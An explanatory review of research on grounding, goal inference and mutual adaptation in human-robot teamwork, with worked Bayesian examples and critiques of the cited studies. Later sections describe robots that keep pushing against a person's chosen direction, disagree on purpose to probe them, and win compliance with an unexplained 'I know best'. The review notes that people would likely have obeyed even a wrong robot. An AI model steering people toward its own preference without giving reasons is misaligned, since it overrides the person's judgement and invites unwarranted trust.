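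*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises two principles from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. Under the grounding criterion, people stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. A nod may be enough when moving a cheap table, but not a piano. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to keep their combined work low, even if one of them has to do more. It is often easier to say "the spiral one" and wait for a question than to compose a perfect description. Pairs who keep talking about the same objects usually settle on shorter names for them.

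The robots on the simulated spacecraft had a basic form of grounding. After accepting an order, a robot would say what it was doing, such as moving to area Alpha, so the participant could catch a speech-recognition error. This check was needed because the robots understood and could carry out only about half of the instructions in each condition.

Language models have made robots' speech far more fluent, but fluency can hide a lack of grounding. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models perform fewer grounding acts than people and tend to presume common ground. It also addresses whether grounding survives when an AI assistant compresses a conversation into stored memory and acts on it in a later session.

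Poelitz and colleagues built their benchmark around a puzzle that neither partner can solve alone. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker with 24 similar-looking pieces must recreate the pattern from the helper's messages. They had 40 people solve a practice puzzle and then four more with the language model GPT-4.1, which was the helper for half of them and the worker for the rest. Half of the pairs had a shared view, in which the helper received pictures of the worker's progress.

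People paired with GPT-4.1 solved significantly more puzzles with the shared view, as human pairs do in earlier research. Without a shared view, human pairs talk more to make up for what they can't see. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 who lacked it used about as many words as those who had it, and asked for clarification and made repairs less often. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. In one exchange, a person asked whether they had placed a piece correctly, and the model replied that it couldn't see and moved on to the next piece. In another, a person had to tell the model to rotate the same piece again in the next puzzle.

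The model referred to pieces by identification numbers from its own software, and some participants adapted by using those numbers too. Poelitz and colleagues did not run human pairs on the same puzzle, so the comparison with people relies on older experiments. They also limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which was already an old model in 2026.

### When is it worth checking?

People would soon tire of a robot that confirmed everything. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32 people and a one-armed physical robot. The robot either confirmed its understanding before acting or acted without asking. It also either interpreted requests correctly or misread them in plausible ways, such as taking "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities. Each of the four combinations had eight participants, who all did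 a low-stakes task (stocking a grocery shelf) and a high-stakes one (preparing an injection for a critically ill patient). Both tasks were simulated with props.

Whether the robot understood correctly was the only factor that significantly affected how much common ground people felt they had with it. Confirming first made no significant difference (p = 0.096). Misunderstandings also made people rate their own communication effort higher. Confirmations appeared to raise effort ratings too, slightly less when the stakes were high, but both results are doubtful because four of the seven standard errors in that model are exactly 0.002. That is implausibly small for 32 people and suggests that the software failed to estimate them properly.

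In the interviews, people said the robot took the least effort to work with when it silently did the right thing, but when it silently did the wrong thing, they had to notice and correct the error themselves. They were more willing to accept confirmations in the medical task, and often found them reassuring. This fits the grounding criterion, because a mistake with an injection does more harm than an extra question.

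These are all ratings of how well people felt understood, and people can be wrong about that. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people working with a robot that put little effort into communication came to believe in common ground that did not exist. When the robot showed them how it represented the scene, they reached real agreement.

### Finding mismatches in what people say

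A robot that listens to its team might find mismatches without having to ask. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied 20 pairs playing a video game, using a language model to track what each player appeared to believe. They counted contradictions, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs (which nobody can confirm or refute), and omissions (where one partner's model lacks something the other knows). They found 1,447 mismatches, between 44 and 176 per pair. Omissions were by far the most common, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

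The game was bound to produce omissions, because one player had the written instructions and the other had the good binoculars. Many of these omissions may have been harmless, since research on transactive memory suggests that teammates can work well together while knowing different things. The photographer only needs to know what affects the next photograph. A robot that reported every omission would tell its teammates many things they don't need to know.

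The number of mismatches in a pair's first three rounds predicted the number in the fourth (r = 0.56). Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that some pairs may just have had consistently more mismatches than others. Their evidence that mismatches hurt performance comes from two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19, and the other scored 5.

The detector can also be wrong. In an earlier test on six team conversations, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*) found that language models did well on straightforward passages but made systematic errors with spatial reasoning and the stumbles of natural speech, both of which are common when two people are moving a table through a door.

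### Can a language model tell what a partner is thinking?

Researchers can check a model's guesses about people's thoughts only if they know what those people were thinking. For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 pairs of people about a task they had done together. In each pair, a guide whose map showed a route described it by text message to a follower, who drew it on a map without the route. Afterwards, the participants went through their actions one by one, 2,987 in total, and chose labels for how clear the team's goal was, what they thought their partner had understood and why they had acted. Short interviews during the task helped them remember.

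Chen and colleagues then had language models predict the next label. The table gives the range for four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. It also shows how often participants chose the most common label in the test sessions, averaged over both roles.

| What the model predicted | Possible labels | Most common label | Correct for guides | Correct for followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
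| Clarity of the team's goal | 4 | 57% | 35–56% | 64–75% |
| What the partner had understood | 5 | 65% | 34–58% | 67–76% |
| Reason for the person's own action | 6 | 42% | 23–32% | 52–60% |

For followers, the models probably did somewhat better than a program that always guessed the most common label. For guides, they may have done worse, though the comparison is rough because the common labels may differ by role. A much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained on their data reached 65 to 88 per cent for followers but was no better for guides. All the models were also given the person's labels for earlier actions, which a robot would not have. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to infer a guide's private planning from a few text messages.

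The participants' judgements may also be unreliable. They labelled only 3 or 4 per cent of actions as showing a misunderstanding, yet on average 66 per cent of a finished drawing lay on the correct route. Clumsy drawing may explain some of the error. When guides could watch the drawing live, pairs reported being more aligned throughout, but their routes were no more accurate (65 per cent, against 67 per cent when guides couldn't see it).

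### Is the robot's record only a guess?

A robot never has access to a person's beliefs, so when it compares its record with "what the person believes", it is only comparing two parts of its own database. In the trolley example, the robot inferred the second column from where the person had been standing. If they had glanced through a window, the column would have been wrong.

The objection does not make the record useless, because people also have to infer one another's beliefs. It does mean that the robot should treat each entry as uncertain and look for evidence. Suppose the hallway is noisy, and the robot gives even odds that the person took in its warning. In an invented example, people who understood say "okay" 95 per cent of the time, and people who misheard say it 60 per cent of the time, out of politeness. After an "okay", the probability that the person understood is

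(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61.

Suppose the person then says, "Right, anticlockwise because of the trolley." If 70 per cent of people who understood but only 5 per cent of those who misheard would say this, the probability that the person understood rises to 0.93. The speech rule in the 2017 design would have recorded the belief as soon as the robot judged that the person had heard. Its designers say that probabilities could be added, but they leave most of that work to others.

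Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, distinguish between people's mental models, a machine's representations, and whether the actions of people and machines fit together. An observer can directly check only the last two. Their own team at Microsoft kept its goals, plans and 186 meeting transcripts where both people and AI agents could read them. The written goals often became outdated as the team's thinking changed in meetings, but the agents still consulted them first. In another team they studied, an agent asked three colleagues the same question and got three different answers, which revealed a disagreement that the team's shared files had not shown.

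A robot can ask about a trolley because the trolley is in its record. It has more trouble with unspoken reasons, which were also the hardest thing for the language models to predict in the map task. The person in the doorway may say "Anticlockwise, okay" and mean it, while knowing that the turn will hurt their bad shoulder. If the robot's record doesn't include the shoulder, the robot won't find a mismatch to repair.

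## How does a robot infer what its partner is trying to do?

In the 2017 design for a shared record, the robot learns of a goal when one teammate proposes it and another accepts. But people often start on a job without announcing it. Suppose the table is already through the doorway, and the person and the robot still have to fetch a chair from beside the window and a lamp from the far wall. If the person walks off without saying which one they are going for, the robot has to infer it so that it can fetch the other.

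The usual method is Bayesian goal inference, which applies the belief update from the table example to a fixed list of goals:

P(g | all movements so far) ∝ P(latest movement | g) × P(g | earlier movements).

The sign ∝ means that the robot works out the right-hand side for every goal *g* on the list and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Say the robot starts at even odds and the person steps towards the window. Someone who wants the chair would do this with probability 0.8. Someone who wants the lamp would do it with probability 0.3, perhaps to get round a box. The probability that the person wants the chair becomes

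(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73.

A second step towards the window raises it to 0.88.

The 0.8 and 0.3 come from an assumption called noisy rationality, which is that people act roughly efficiently towards their goal but not perfectly. In its standard form,

P(step | g) ∝ exp(β × V_g),

where V_g is how valuable it is, for someone with goal *g*, to be where the step leads. The value rises as they get closer to the goal. The number β sets how efficient the robot expects people to be. At zero, every step is equally likely whatever the goal, and at very high values people almost always take the best step. If the example used a β of 1, doubling it would change the two probabilities to 0.94 and 0.16, and a single step would then make the robot 86 per cent sure of the chair. A robot with too high a β will jump to conclusions when someone is only walking round a box.

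The designer supplies the list of goals, the values and β, and the robot infers only which listed goal best fits the person's behaviour. Even a goal that fits well may not show what the person cares about, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Testing goal inference with people

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested the method in a web-based game. Each participant controlled a cartoon figure on a scooter and worked with an on-screen robot to clear five or six circles as fast as possible. Either partner could clear an orange circle alone by reaching it, but a blue circle needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. Participants clicked on a circle and their figure travelled there along a curve. The researchers chose curved paths because a straight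 one would have revealed the goal almost immediately.

The robot that used goal inference worked in three steps.

1. Before anyone moved, it computed the fastest way to divide and order the circles between the two partners.
2. As the person's figure moved, it updated its belief and took the most probable circle to be the person's goal.
3. If that goal did not fit the current plan, it computed a new plan for both partners, with the inferred goal as the person's first task.

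If a robot that adapts to its partner planned to fetch the chair but saw the person set off towards the window, it would leave the chair to them and fetch the lamp instead.

The robot's model of the person is inconsistent. Step 2 models people as noisy, but the planner in step 3 assumes that after their current goal they will follow the best joint plan exactly, even though nobody has shown it to them. Liu and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic", but suggest that it did little damage because the robot replanned whenever the person departed from the plan.

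The researchers compared this "Bayesian" robot with three others. A fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible. A reactive robot replanned only once the person had reached a circle. An "oracle" robot received the person's choice at the moment of the click, as if its inference were perfect. Everyone worked with the fixed and reactive robots, half also worked with the Bayesian robot, and the other half with the oracle. Each person played 15 layouts with each of their three robots, for a total of 45 rounds. The researchers recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error.

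| Compared with the reactive robot | Fixed | Bayesian | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a round | 0.52 s slower | 0.47 s faster | 0.69 s faster |
| Orange circles the robot cleared, out of 39 | 1.2 fewer | 4.0 more | 2.3 more |
| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | 0.72 lower | 0.91 higher | 1.44 higher |

All these differences are statistically significant. The ratings covered fluency, trust, capability, the robot's contribution and how well it perceived the person's goals. Participants also ranked the predictive robots above the reactive one, and the reactive one above the fixed one. The time savings are small. The clock stopped while participants were choosing a circle, so the experiment cannot show whether a predictive robot made choosing easier.

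The Bayesian robot inferred the wrong goal 27 per cent of the time, and up to 41 per cent on the hardest layout. It still beat the reactive robot, so a robot does not have to guess very accurately to be useful, at least when it can correct a wrong guess within seconds. Liu and colleagues expected the oracle to clear more circles than the Bayesian robot, but it cleared fewer. They suspect that the Bayesian robot sometimes guessed wrongly and took another circle itself as a result. A robot that does more of the work therefore does not always understand its partner better. A better sign may be how rarely both partners went for the same orange circle. This happened 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 with the reactive one, 8.6 with the Bayesian one and 1.5 with the oracle.

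The researchers set the rewards for both the planner and the participants, programming the planner to minimise time and paying participants small bonuses for finishing quickly. Every possible goal was visible on the screen, and participants chose a new goal only after reaching the previous one. A robot can't count on any of these conditions outside a game.

### When the goal is not on the list

Suppose the person is walking to the window to open it, but the robot's list of goals contains only the chair and the lamp, whose probabilities must add up to 1. After five steps towards the window, the robot assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the chair. It would reach the same figure if the movements had fitted both goals poorly, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.03, because only the ratio between them matters. The robot therefore can't judge from its confidence whether the list is complete.

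In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model keep rewriting the list of possible goals while a person steers a robot arm with a joystick. The model receives a description of the scene and proposes goals such as "open the oven". The robot then weighs each goal by how well the joystick movements match what it would do to achieve that goal, again assuming noisy rationality. Once it is more than 80 per cent sure of the goal, it adds some help. If the person steers away from what every goal on the list would require, the robot stops helping and leaves them in full control.

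The robot stops collecting proposals when it estimates a 95 per cent chance that the next one would repeat a goal it already has. With 20 proposals, this happens when only one goal has appeared exactly once (1 − 1/20 = 0.95). The estimate measures how thoroughly the robot has sampled the language model's suggestions, so it doesn't account for goals the model would never suggest. The check on steering is also limited, because someone going to open the window moves much like someone going for the chair.

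In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to steering unaided and to two other forms of assistance. With it, participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as when steering unaided, but spent less of that time at the controls.

Producing the right goal is much harder than recognising it. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a study from Meta, tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, as assistants for devices such as smart glasses. The best model picked the right goal from several options 84 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people. When models had to generate the goal themselves, their answers were relevant only 55 per cent of the time.

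*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. The model chose the right explanation of someone's behaviour in a video from five options 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people. When it had to write its own options before choosing one, its answers scored 19 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones, about the same as an off-the-shelf model that answered directly. Word overlap penalises correct answers that use different words, but the model had no clear advantage on the other measures either.

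*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a robot that infers what a cook is making from the cook's actions and vague requests such as "something sweet and healthy". Over 967 simulated meals averaging about 23 steps, the robot made 4.9 mistakes per meal when it had to come up with the possible dishes itself and 1.9 when it had a complete list of all 30. It could also ask a question when its uncertainty outweighed a penalty for interrupting, which was highest just after the last question. Questions reduced the mistakes to 4.1 without the list and 1.6 with it. In one of three trials with a physical robot, it asked a person who wanted something healthy whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and learned from the answer that they were making a salad.

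### When different goals look the same

If a person has to pass the window to reach the lamp, their first few steps are equally likely whether their goal is the window or the lamp, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. The robot then needs another source of information.

A robot can infer its partner's goal partly from knowledge of what people usually do. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a person steering a robot that holds a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the laptop is nearer, the pot is the more likely target because people usually pour pasta into pots. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to make such judgements. Thirteen people used it to steer a wheeled robot through three household tasks. They succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when steering unaided and 45 per cent with a Bayesian method that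 judged the target by its distance from the gripper.

The Bayesian method had no information about where pasta goes, so that result does not count against Bayes' rule itself. A robot might begin 95 per cent sure that the person is aiming for the pot rather than the laptop. If it then sees a movement that has probability 0.8 when the target is the laptop and 0.3 when it is the pot, the probability of the laptop rises from 5 per cent to only 12 per cent. A vision-language model has much the same effect as those starting odds. Casper asks the model the same question several times and offers help only if enough of the answers agree, and the person can then accept or refuse. Requiring agreement reduced false predictions, although the model's answers can all be wrong in the same way.

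*I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates the current action from the "mission" it serves, because a robot that sees someone grasp an apple can't tell from the grasp alone whether the apple is going into a basket or to another person. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recordings of robots at work, labelled with every action and its mission. On new recordings, its descriptions of the mission had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones (1 would be identical in meaning), compared with 0.55 for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna. The trained model scored 0.78 at the start of an action, before any movement was visible, so most of its success must come from the scene and the list of completed steps. It may therefore do worse with someone who wants something unusual.

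In five tasks with a physical arm, people using the trained model spent 40 per cent less time steering than those using GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks did not always finish sooner, because the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator. The model does not reliably indicate when it is likely to be wrong, so the operator has to approve each mission before the robot takes over.

People can also use a partner's gaze to tell similar movements apart, but most vision-language models can't. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people were right 76 per cent of the time when asked which of four objects someone was looking at. GPT-5.2 was right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

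A robot can also steer its partner towards a choice that reveals their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cook whose ingredients so far would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches something that both dishes need, leaving the cook to show which dish they are making by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan. In simulations of 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this approach added 0.7 unnecessary steps per meal, compared with 11.0 for a Bayesian method that did not steer the cook towards revealing choices. The robot knew every recipe in advance and the simulated cooks never strayed from theirs, so the advantage would probably be smaller with real people.

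### When the goal changes

The basic method treats the goal as fixed until the person reaches it. If the person takes five steps towards the chair and then decides to get the lamp, the earlier steps still count in full, so the person must take four steps in the other direction before the robot rates the lamp as more likely. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by capping the robot's confidence in any goal at 95 per cent. Three steps would then be enough.

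The robot's own actions may change a person's goal. A cook who hasn't decided between salad and stew may settle on stew because the robot has just put out a pan. The robot would then infer that the cook had wanted stew all along. Ghose and colleagues assume a fixed goal in both of their cooking studies and list this assumption as a limitation of the earlier one. Nikolaidis and colleagues instead let the goal change as the person adapts to the robot, so the robot must also estimate how willing the person is to change.

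## How does a robot judge whether its partner will change strategy?

Suppose the person pushes the table anticlockwise, the robot pushes clockwise, and the table stays where it is. The robot can now tell which way the person wants to turn, but not whether they would switch if it kept pushing. Some people would give in after one failed push because they don't much care, and others would keep resisting for a long time. A robot that guesses wrongly will either follow a poor plan that its partner would happily have dropped, or keep pushing against a partner who won't give in.

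The bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced in 2016, represents a person's willingness to change strategy as a single number. The robot estimates this number from how the person responds to disagreement. In their 2025 review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang still name the model as an example of those that guide mutual adaptation.

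### Modes, memory and adaptability

A mode is one of a small set of ways to do the joint task. A designer can write the modes or have software extract them from recordings of people doing the task. Turning the table has two modes, clockwise and anticlockwise, which call for opposite pushes, so a single push shows which one a person is following. In many tasks, the mode is harder to identify. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot has to treat the person's mode as hidden too.

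The model assumes that people remember only the last *k* steps and take the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps. The robot identifies the person's mode the same way. The assumption of limited memory is a version of Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It suits carrying a table, where a person is unlikely to review the whole history before each move. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect it to suit poker poorly, because players consider long histories and one another's beliefs.

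Adaptability, written α, is the probability that a person switches from their own mode to the one the robot is showing. If the two modes differ, then at the next step

P(switch to the robot's mode) = α and P(keep own mode) = 1 − α.

Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches at the first opportunity. Someone with α = 0.25 takes four opportunities on average. The robot treats α as fixed for the whole task.

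The model also allows a small probability that the person takes an action that fits neither partner's mode, which leaves the robot's estimate of α unchanged. When there are only two modes, every action fits one of them, so the robot counts an accidental action as a real refusal or a real switch.

### What the robot can see

The planner uses this model in a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which is a partially observable Markov decision process whose state has a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*. The robot needs a belief only about *y*. In the table task, *x* consists of the table's angle and the modes that both partners followed in the last three steps, and *y* is α.

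The split saves computation. Ong, Png and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 headings in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*. If all three are uncertain, the vehicle's belief is a list of 12,500 probabilities. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope supply the depth and heading, it needs only 100. The table task has 734 visible states and five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), or 3,670 combinations, but the robot tracks only five probabilities at any moment.

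A program computes an approximately optimal policy before the task begins. During the task, the robot looks up the policy's action for its current belief, watches what the person does, and updates the belief.

### Updating the estimate of α

The robot again uses Bayes' rule to update its belief. A person with adaptability α refuses to switch with probability 1 − α, so after a refusal the robot multiplies its probability for each value of α by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 1. After a switch, it multiplies by α instead. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the five values, its belief changes as follows.

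| α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals | After one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The mean is also the robot's forecast, the probability it gives to the person switching at the next step.

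The robot does not treat the first clash as a refusal. The person had not yet seen the robot push, so they had no robot mode to switch to, and the robot's belief stays at even odds. The belief also stays the same while the partners agree, because the person then has nothing to adapt to.

If the person refuses to switch and then switches, the mean returns to 0.5, but the robot's belief has changed. The refusal ruled out α = 1, and the switch ruled out α = 0. Later actions cannot restore either value, which is a drawback if the person switched by mistake.

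In a follow-up on the same task, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) replaced the starting assumption of even odds with odds learned from people. They estimated each person's α as the number of times the person switched divided by the number of disagreements. Someone who switched after four disagreements scored 1/4. The robot then used the distribution of these scores as its starting belief about the next partner.

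### Why the robot insists and then yields

Whether it is worth pushing on depends on the belief, the rewards for the two ways of turning, and how much delay costs. The 2017 follow-up gave 20 points for turning the table clockwise and 15 for anticlockwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a single shared push finishes the job and that the robot can always collect 15 points at once by giving in. If *m* is the mean of its belief about α, pushing clockwise once more and then giving in is worth

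20*m* + 0.9 × 15 × (1 − *m*).

Before any refusal, *m* is 0.5 and the formula gives 16.75, which is better than 15, so the robot persists. After one refusal it gives 15.13, which is only just above 15, and the robot still persists. After two it gives 14.58, and the robot yields. The break-even point is an *m* of about 0.23.

Even the opening push is worth making. The robot knows that the person will start anticlockwise, so its own clockwise push will fail and use up a step, but the push shows the person the other mode and lets the robot learn more from the next one. If the robot can insist again after one refusal, the position after the opening clash is worth 16.81. Discounted by one step, that is 15.13, again just above the 15 for giving in immediately.

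The robot stops insisting because its estimate of the person changes. If it knew for certain that α was 0.25, it would learn nothing from another refusal. Insisting for as long as it took would still be worth 15.38, so it would never give in. When α is uncertain, each refusal raises the robot's estimate of the chance of another, until waiting for a switch is no longer worth the delay.

The rewards set by the designer determine how long the robot persists before yielding. If anticlockwise were worth 10 points instead of 15, the same robot would yield only after the fourth refusal. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike a cross-trained robot, this one maximises its own reward function, which may differ from the person's. They justify this by noting that robots can have information their partners lack.

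Their papers also describe yielding as a way to keep the person's trust, but the reward function doesn't include trust. The reward is positive at the two finished positions and zero everywhere else, so the robot yields to save time. Any resulting gain in trust is a welcome side effect, and it depends on the model's numerical values favoring yielding.

The same logic can produce odder behaviour in longer tasks. Suppose the robot and a person have to move a table out of a room and then down a narrow corridor, where a disagreement would do more harm than in the room. According to Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot might deliberately disagree with its partner in the room to find out how they react, even if they were already moving the table in the best way. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues does something similar to find out its partner's goal.

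### When both partners switch at once

In a pilot with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set *k* to 1, so that only the previous step counted. Most participants were happy with the robot, but some were strongly dissatisfied. In 23 per cent of the runs, both partners kept switching directions at the same time, so their choices still conflicted.

A run of this kind might go as follows.

| Attempt | Person pushes | Robot pushes |
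|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticlockwise | Clockwise |
| 2 | Anticlockwise | Clockwise |
| 3 | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
| 4 | Anticlockwise | |

After the second attempt, the robot takes the person to be stubborn and gives in, but the person gives in at the same time. On the fourth attempt, the person goes back to their original direction, anticlockwise. A robot with *k* = 1 looks only at the third attempt, when it was pushing anticlockwise itself, so it mistakes the person's return for adaptation and raises its estimate of α. It then pushes clockwise because it believes its partner is easily led.

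With *k* = 3, the robot counts two anticlockwise pushes out of three for the person and two clockwise pushes out of three for itself. It correctly treats the fourth push as a refusal. In the five-value example, the mean is 0.5 after the third attempt, and the fourth push raises it to 0.58 if *k* is 1 and lowers it to 0.43 if *k* is 3.

A longer memory makes planning more complex and the robot slower to react when a person does change strategy. Two partners with two modes each have 4 possible histories when *k* is 1, 64 when it is 3 and 1,024 when it is 5, and the planner has to account for all of them. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose 3 because it described people's behaviour well in this task, but the best value may differ in other tasks.

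### The table-carrying experiment

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues analysed data from 69 people recruited online and paid 50 cents each. Participants saw the robot, a mobile machine with arms called HERB, only in video clips. Turning the table clockwise left HERB facing the door, where its forward sensor could detect the way out, while turning it anticlockwise left HERB facing into the room. Participants did not know that this mattered and chose the direction they preferred. To make anticlockwise more attractive, the researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly that way.

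Participants pushed by clicking buttons. If HERB pushed the same way, a clip showed the table turning. If not, the table stayed still and a message reported the disagreement. Each person worked with one of three versions of the robot:

- The fixed robot always pushed clockwise, so the only way to finish was to go along with it.
- The mutually adaptive robot used the model, with *k* = 3 and even starting odds on α. Participants did the task with it twice.
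- The cross-trained robot did one round in its normal role and one with the roles swapped, then carried out the task with what it had learned.

With the mutually adaptive robot, 57 per cent of people ended up turning the table clockwise, compared with 26 per cent of those who had cross-trained (p = 0.036). These figures correspond to 13 and 6 people out of 23. With groups this small, the difference is less certain than the published p-value implies. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on large samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the same counts. The 57 per cent figure is better supported, because 60 per cent of people adapted to the same kind of robot in the 2017 follow-up.

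The comparison with cross-training also favours the new robot by design, because the percentages measure how often people adopted the robot's goal. The fixed robot scored 100 per cent on that measure. The cross-trained robot was meant to follow people, so if 74 per cent of them kept their own direction, it was mostly working as intended.

The case against the fixed robot therefore rests on what people thought of it. They agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it was mutually adaptive (p = 0.048), but their satisfaction with the team's performance and their sense of how well they had collaborated did not differ significantly. The trust result is borderline and would not remain significant after correcting for the number of statements tested.

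One person who did not want to adapt called the fixed robot "stubborn" and complained that it would not let them turn the table the way that took the least work. A fifth of the people who worked with the fixed robot made negative comments like this about its behaviour or programming. Of those with the mutually adaptive robot, 26 per cent remarked that it had adapted to them. Some people who gave in excused HERB by suggesting that it probably could not move backwards.

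Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested whether guiding people lowered the robot's ratings by more than half a point on a five-point scale, compared with cross-training. After correcting for multiple tests, they could rule out a drop that large for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration. This is good evidence that a robot can push back a little without annoying people, at least in a task of a few clicks.

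The experiment can't show whether estimating α was necessary. In the worked example above, the policy amounts to pushing clockwise three times and then giving in. A robot that followed this rule without modeling its partner might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test one. The model does have the advantage of deriving the number of pushes from the rewards, and it would matter more in a task with several stages.

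### How much the 57 per cent tells a designer

Participants in the experiment clicked buttons rather than lifting a table, so trying a different action took little effort. A person carrying a real table through a doorway feels its weight and the robot's force, and may not want to push three times to find out who gives in.

The preferences were also weak, because participants had formed them moments earlier, with help from a hint about the starting angle, and had no reason to keep them except slight convenience. Someone who prefers anticlockwise because of a bad shoulder would probably have a much lower α. The researchers sensibly excluded people who wanted to turn clockwise from the start, since those people had nothing to adapt to. The 57 per cent therefore describes only people who initially disagreed with the robot, not how often the general public would adopt its strategy.

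Having only two modes also makes the task easier. The robot never has to infer what the person is doing, and the person can't propose a compromise, such as tipping the table on its side. A designer could add more modes, which would make the planning problem larger, but the model would still exclude any solution that nobody had listed, just as goal inference excludes unlisted goals.

### What if the robot can speak?

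A robot could also ask its partner to turn the other way. In the follow-up, Nikolaidis and colleagues let the planner choose between pushing and talking. They modeled the person with a second hidden number, compliance, which is the probability of switching after a spoken command. It is separate from α because someone who resists a push may willingly follow a spoken command.

A study with 151 people compared three robots. One could only push, one could also give a command ("Let's rotate the table clockwise"), and one could also describe its own knowledge ("I think I know the best way of doing the task").

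| What the robot could do | People who switched to clockwise |
|---|---|
| Push only | 60% |
| Push and give commands | 100% |
| Push and claim to know best | 79% |

Commands differed significantly from each of the other two, but the difference between those two, 79 and 60 per cent, was not significant. Commands left trust at about the same level as pushing alone. The researchers could not establish this for the claim to know best, and participants' comments suggest why. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a further test with 52 people, the robot dropped the "I think", in case it had sounded unsure. This time 90 per cent switched, not significantly more than before, and people still did not seem to believe the robot's claim.

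Participants had no way to check the claim. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to give the actual reason, that its forward camera can't see the door, but they did not test this. That explanation would have been the most useful to participants, who could have weighed the camera's limitation against their own reasons. Instead, the robot gave an order without a reason, and everyone obeyed. This helps when the robot is right about the table, but participants would presumably have obeyed just as readily if it had been wrong.

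### Does adaptability stay the same?

A fixed α implies that the robot's pushing reveals how stubborn people are but doesn't make them more or less stubborn. Nikolaidis and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly for the talking robot, whose claim to know best could change the person's α. They also studied repeated trials and a second task in which a person and a robot pass each other in a hallway. Other researchers have replaced α with a quantity that changes.

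In Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, insisting is what makes people stubborn. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and the person's discomfort *g* builds up with every step that probably goes against their preferred route. Stubbornness is then

φ = φ₀ × exp(g/η),

where φ₀ is its starting level and η is how tolerant the person is. The robot leads while φ is at most 1 and follows once it is higher. Take someone who starts at 0.5, and suppose that each step has an even chance of going against their wishes, so that *g* grows by 0.5 a step. With an η of 5 they take over after seven steps, and with an η of 15 after 21. Both values come from the study, in which 20 people watched videos of a robot leading the way and indicated when they would stop following it.

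In one simulated run, the robot and the person preferred different gaps between the obstacles. By the time the person's stubbornness crossed the threshold, the pair had moved so far that the robot's gap had become the better choice for the person too. Mahmud and colleagues count this as successful influence because the team took the lower-cost route. But the robot had led the person to a new position without changing their preferences about routes, so their agreement at that point is weak evidence that they would have agreed at the start.

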